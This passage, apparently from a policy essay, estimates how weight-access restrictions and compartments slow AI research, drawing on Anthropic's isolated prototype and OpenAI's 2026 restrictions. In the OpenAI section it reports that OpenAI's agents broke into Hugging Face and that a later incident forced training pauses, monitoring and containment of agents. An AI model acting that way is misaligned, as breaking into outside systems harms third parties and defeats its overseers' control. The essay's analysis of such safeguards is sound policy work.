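For a researcher who fills three quarters of her waiting time with other work, cutting the wait from a day to 40 minutes saves far more time than cutting it from 40 minutes to five. A company should therefore speed up its slowest approvals first. Once waits are below about half an hour, reducing the number of requests helps more than speeding up approvals. In an earlier example, each researcher made only thirty requests a year, which at 20 minutes each would take up 0.5% of their time.

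The time lost may also be spread unevenly across researchers. If the same 900 weekly requests all came from 30 interpretability researchers, at 30 each, those researchers would lose ten hours a week, a quarter of their time, while the company's average stayed at 2.5%. This pattern is quite likely because interpretability needs the weights more than most research does, and the lost time would fall on people who study whether models are safe.

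The estimate counts only the requesters' time. If a proper check takes five minutes, approvers would spend 75 hours a week on 900 requests. A team of ten engineers maintaining the access system would add 400 hours, more than the researchers lose. Including the researchers' lost time, the total is 775 hours a week, equal to 6.5% of the researchers' time. A start-up with 30 researchers might need almost as large a team, which it could hardly afford.

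### What compartments do to a research question

A company that also wants to protect its research ideas, such as training methods and ways to run models more cheaply, has to restrict what people tell one another. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to these ideas. Its main tool is the compartment, a group of people who share one body of information and keep it from everyone else.

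They illustrate each level with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a method that trains models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how its efficiency depends on the data.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets an answer | What she receives |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments | A colleague pastes the recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The full recipe |
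| 1 | She opens the other team's files | The full recipe |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's lead | A summary |
| 3 | The owner of the recipe's compartment authorises a transfer, and a researcher inside it writes a summary | A summary without the techniques or settings |
| 4 | Two people inside the compartment approve, and the system marks the copy as hers | The same, with limits on sharing anything she writes from it |
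| 5 | An office passes on her request, since she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over on a removable drive | The same |

At level 2, the restriction requires a conversation between managers. From level 3 up, the person who writes the summary has to guess which details Dr. Chen will need. If the answer raises another question, she has to start the process again, and she may decide not to bother. She also can't notice something in the recipe that nobody thought to ask about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote the scenarios to show how little an attacker would get at each level, so they don't estimate the delay or what Dr. Chen might have discovered with the full recipe.

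Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to impose little burden, level 3 to impose noticeable constraints, and levels 4 and 5 to change how a company operates. Level 4 would ban AI coding assistants that run on outside machines and allow remote work only from approved, fixed locations. At level 5, researchers in the most sensitive compartments could belong to only one, and some might have to live on site. They consider the one-compartment rule particularly difficult in AI, where researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

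These are expert judgements, not measurements, and they come from twenty specialists, most of them in security and only one with expertise in AI research. The specialists disagreed strongly about measures that would significantly reduce productivity. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it would have this effect, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the loss in a given company.

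Companies use compartments to keep ideas secret, but they can restrict weights without them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. Such a company would stop Ana from copying a checkpoint but let her discuss it with almost anyone who needed to know. The separation isn't perfect, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the ideas behind them. Still, the objection that weight restrictions would end open discussion applies mostly to restrictions on ideas.

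### Anthropic's isolated prototype

Anthropic has built a small version of a highly secure research environment, partly to find out how much it would slow people down. Its *Previous goals* page (2026) records how the project changed.

In February 2026 Anthropic proposed a "mock secure research environment". It would imitate the company's main workflows on isolated networks, with a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security, and show "what the productivity impact would be". In April Anthropic chose this as one of two ambitious security projects and promised an inventory of components and a first analysis of costs and timelines by 15 May.

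On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September because it wanted the same people to work on more ordinary security improvements first. It also said that early discussions, held before the trial had produced any results, had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

In its October update, Anthropic said it had broadly met the goal. Most of the effort had gone into prototype environments, where it runs workloads to test how much the environments would reduce productivity. It hadn't focused on physical security, so any results will leave out delays from door searches and a phone ban. Anthropic also planned to put inference systems into isolated environments soon.

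The update doesn't give a productivity figure or explain what Anthropic counts as productivity. Running a workload in isolation shows how much slower the job gets, but it wouldn't necessarily show how much longer a researcher's work takes when she can't search the internet for an error message or install a software library.

The plan to start with inference makes sense because its software changes less often than research code. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says such isolated sites are possible with today's technology, but that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. Researchers could perhaps tolerate the limited connections, but fixed software would stop most of them from working. Isolating inference would therefore protect many copies of the weights but leave open whether research can move to isolated sites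 too.

### OpenAI's restrictions after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI restricted research systems that were already in use. Its account comes closer to describing how such restrictions disrupt research. OpenAI says it first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way to execute code, then checked each job individually. Some jobs resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

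On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the stricter environment. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, which spared the work that the restrictions were meant to support some of the disruption. Mia Glaese, who leads that research, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

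OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had taken substantial engineering and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave figures for only parts of this. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a larger run stayed on hold until 28 August. Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it checks. If that model use accounts for half of a training run's computing, monitoring adds about 10% to the run's computing.

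After another incident in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to have an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run.

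Very little of this burden comes from limits on who can read weights. Most of the measures are meant to contain AI agents, and only the reduction in standing privileges directly concerns permissions. OpenAI didn't say how much of the delay each measure caused. Much of the delay came from moving existing jobs to new environments, which a company has to do only once and can do more easily before an emergency. Monitoring, by contrast, adds an expense to every run.

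Both companies are reporting on themselves, and each has reasons to slant its account. A developer that stresses the cost appears responsible and gives regulators a reason to ask for less. It also has to reassure investors, which is a reason to play the cost down. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public while it took on the cost of monitoring. The company that described a "great cost" is probably sincere, but nobody outside it can turn that into a percentage.

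### Exceptions and unofficial copies

Companies' own accounts tend to leave out the harm from workarounds, such as the shared passwords and outside spreadsheets that Sinclair and Smith described in other industries. When staff resort to these, they still lose time, and the data ends up somewhere less safe.

AI research invites the same behaviour because its needs change quickly. OpenAI has accepted the need for exceptions for that reason. A researcher who can't get an exception may, for example, keep a converted checkpoint on a local disk or ask a colleague with access to run her script without reading it.

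A company can tighten its rules so far that more people end up with the weights. Suppose 20 of a company's 300 researchers may read a model's weights, and 5% of the other 280 keep unofficial copies. That makes 34 holders, 14 of whom aren't on any list. The company then cuts the official list to 10, and the extra inconvenience raises the share with unofficial copies to 10% of the remaining 290. Now there are 39 holders, and the company doesn't know about 29 of them. Unofficial copies are also worse than official access because they don't expire and nobody logs their use.

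The company can block most of these copies with the storage rules described earlier, but that doesn't remove the reason people made them. Asking why each copy exists works better. If six people copied a checkpoint because the converter was slow, the company should fix the converter.

The effort of getting access can also change what people choose to study. A researcher who would need three approvals to examine the company's best model may instead examine a small open one that she can use freely. She doesn't break a rule or wait for anybody, but nobody learns what she would have found in the best model. This may be the largest harm to safety research, and an access log wouldn't record it.

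### The argument from competition

Some people think that strict limits cost more than a developer can afford when its rivals are moving fast. Their argument has four premises:

1. Strict limits slow research substantially.
2. A developer that slows down loses customers and its technical lead.
3. Rivals won't accept the same limits.
4. Falling behind would do more harm than the limits prevent.

Whether strict limits slow research substantially depends on what "strict" means. A five-minute approval and a sealed building with on-site housing are both strict compared with open access, but the building would slow research far more. The 2.5% estimate also assumes that the company does nothing to reduce the burden. It could let software approve routine requests for less valuable models, offer narrower roles (as OpenAI did with its AI-suggested roles), or replace raw access with the restricted interfaces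 described earlier. Some of these changes would also improve the approvals themselves, because reviewers who handle fewer requests have less approval fatigue.

The company can also restrict access to only its top models. OpenAI required its strictest safeguards only for work involving Astra and for hacking-related work. If 60 of the 300 researchers work on the most valuable model, limiting only their access reduces the company-wide loss from 2.5% to 0.5%. A fair objection is that those 60 people maintain the company's lead, and they still lose 2.5%. In some cases, they could make fewer access requests by developing analyses on a smaller model first.

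Inc. Russia, summarising an Axios investigation, notes that a developer that delays a release can lose customers and its technical advantage if competitors keep releasing stronger models. It reports that OpenAI acknowledged in November that safety requirements had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Those delays lasted weeks and followed an accident. A 2.5% slowdown, by contrast, amounts to about nine days a year and would rarely decide which company leads, unless the leaders are only days apart.

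Weak controls also delay research. In the estimate above, researchers lose 1.3 weeks a year to access restrictions, while OpenAI's first pause alone held up some of its training for two weeks. It isn't clear that tighter permissions would have prevented the break-in, but limits can prevent more ordinary accidents. Google's engineers estimated that such limits could have prevented or reduced 13% of their outages. If accidents took 5% of research time and the limits prevented 13% of that loss, the company would recover about a quarter of the 2.5% of research time lost to the restrictions.

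Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner doesn't see a delay as simply a loss. She says pacing means that laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She was writing about OpenAI's pause in training, but her reasoning also applies to access rules. If a company can't yet handle a model safely, the time it takes to learn how is part of building the model.

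The claim that rivals won't follow is the hardest to answer. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that the largest developers agree in advance on a level of capability beyond which further progress would need additional safety guarantees, but no binding agreement covers the industry. Anthropic told Axios that it would slow down or delay releases even at a commercial loss, but its policy does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

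A law could apply the same limits to everyone in a country, so that no company was put at a disadvantage to a domestic competitor. But RAND warns that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. The worry about small firms is well founded if each needs its own access team, but weaker if the rules apply only to the most capable models, which small firms seldom train.

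The premise that falling behind does more harm overlooks how theft affects the race. Suppose a developer leads a rival by 26 weeks, and a theft would hand the rival the whole lead. If limits cost 1.3 weeks a year, they pay for themselves, on competitive grounds alone, when they lower the yearly chance of theft by

1.3 / 26 = 5 percentage points.

If approvals take a full day, so that researchers lose 16% of their time, the limits use up about 8.5 weeks. To justify that loss, they would have to lower the chance by about 33 percentage points, which would be implausible for most companies.

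Whether limiting access lowers the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points depends on whose accounts were likely to be compromised. In the earlier table of invented risks, where one compromised account in ten led to stolen weights, cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 10 lowered that chance from 18% to 1%, which would easily justify the limits. If ten administrators account for most of the risk and the same one-in-ten rule applies, removing the other 190 people lowers the chance by only about two points, which would be too little to justify them.

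The calculation also assumes that theft erases the developer's whole lead. Stolen weights let a rival use today's model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen ideas are what help it build the next one. If the weights are worth only half the lead, the access limits have to prevent twice as much theft to break even. The calculation also understates the value of the limits, because it ignores harm to everyone except the two companies. A criminal group that steals a dangerous model may not compete with its developer, and the harm would fall mostly on people who had no say in how the company protected it.

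The competition argument is therefore a good reason not to isolate an entire research company today, but a poor reason to leave a hundred people with standing access to its best model. The argument is strongest against approvals that take a day, and a company can speed those up without abolishing them.

### What a proper measurement would record

A company already holds some of the evidence in its access logs. To find out what its limits cost, it would need to record:

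- how long each request took, including the slowest tenth, and which team made it
- how many requests people abandoned, and how many grants they never used
- how much of each wait researchers filled with other work, from a short question put to a random sample of them
- the hours that approvers and the access team spent
- how many exceptions the company granted, and how many unofficial copies its searches found
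- how long projects took from the first question to a result
- the accidents that the limits probably prevented

The logs would record only what happened under the new rules. To estimate what would have happened without them, the company could apply a restriction to some teams earlier than others, in random order, and compare the teams' progress during the gap. It should randomize whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues who work together would otherwise pass results and access to one another.

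Even a careful comparison would miss a small effect. The number of experiments a researcher finishes varies a lot from month to month. If that variation is half the average, an invented but moderate figure, a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5% slowdown needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 / 0.025)² ≈ 6,300

months of one researcher's work in each group. With 150 researchers on each side, that takes about three and a half years. A 10% slowdown would show up in under three months, or somewhat longer if teammates' results rise and fall together.

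A company should therefore use its logs to add up small delays, and run randomised comparisons for restrictions it expects to slow research a lot, such as an isolated network. Anthropic could test its prototype this way by giving the same research tasks to people inside and outside the isolated environment and counting how many each group finishes.

Neither method finds the experiments that people never proposed. The company could ask its researchers every few months what they would study if access were easy, and check whether the list for its best model keeps growing.
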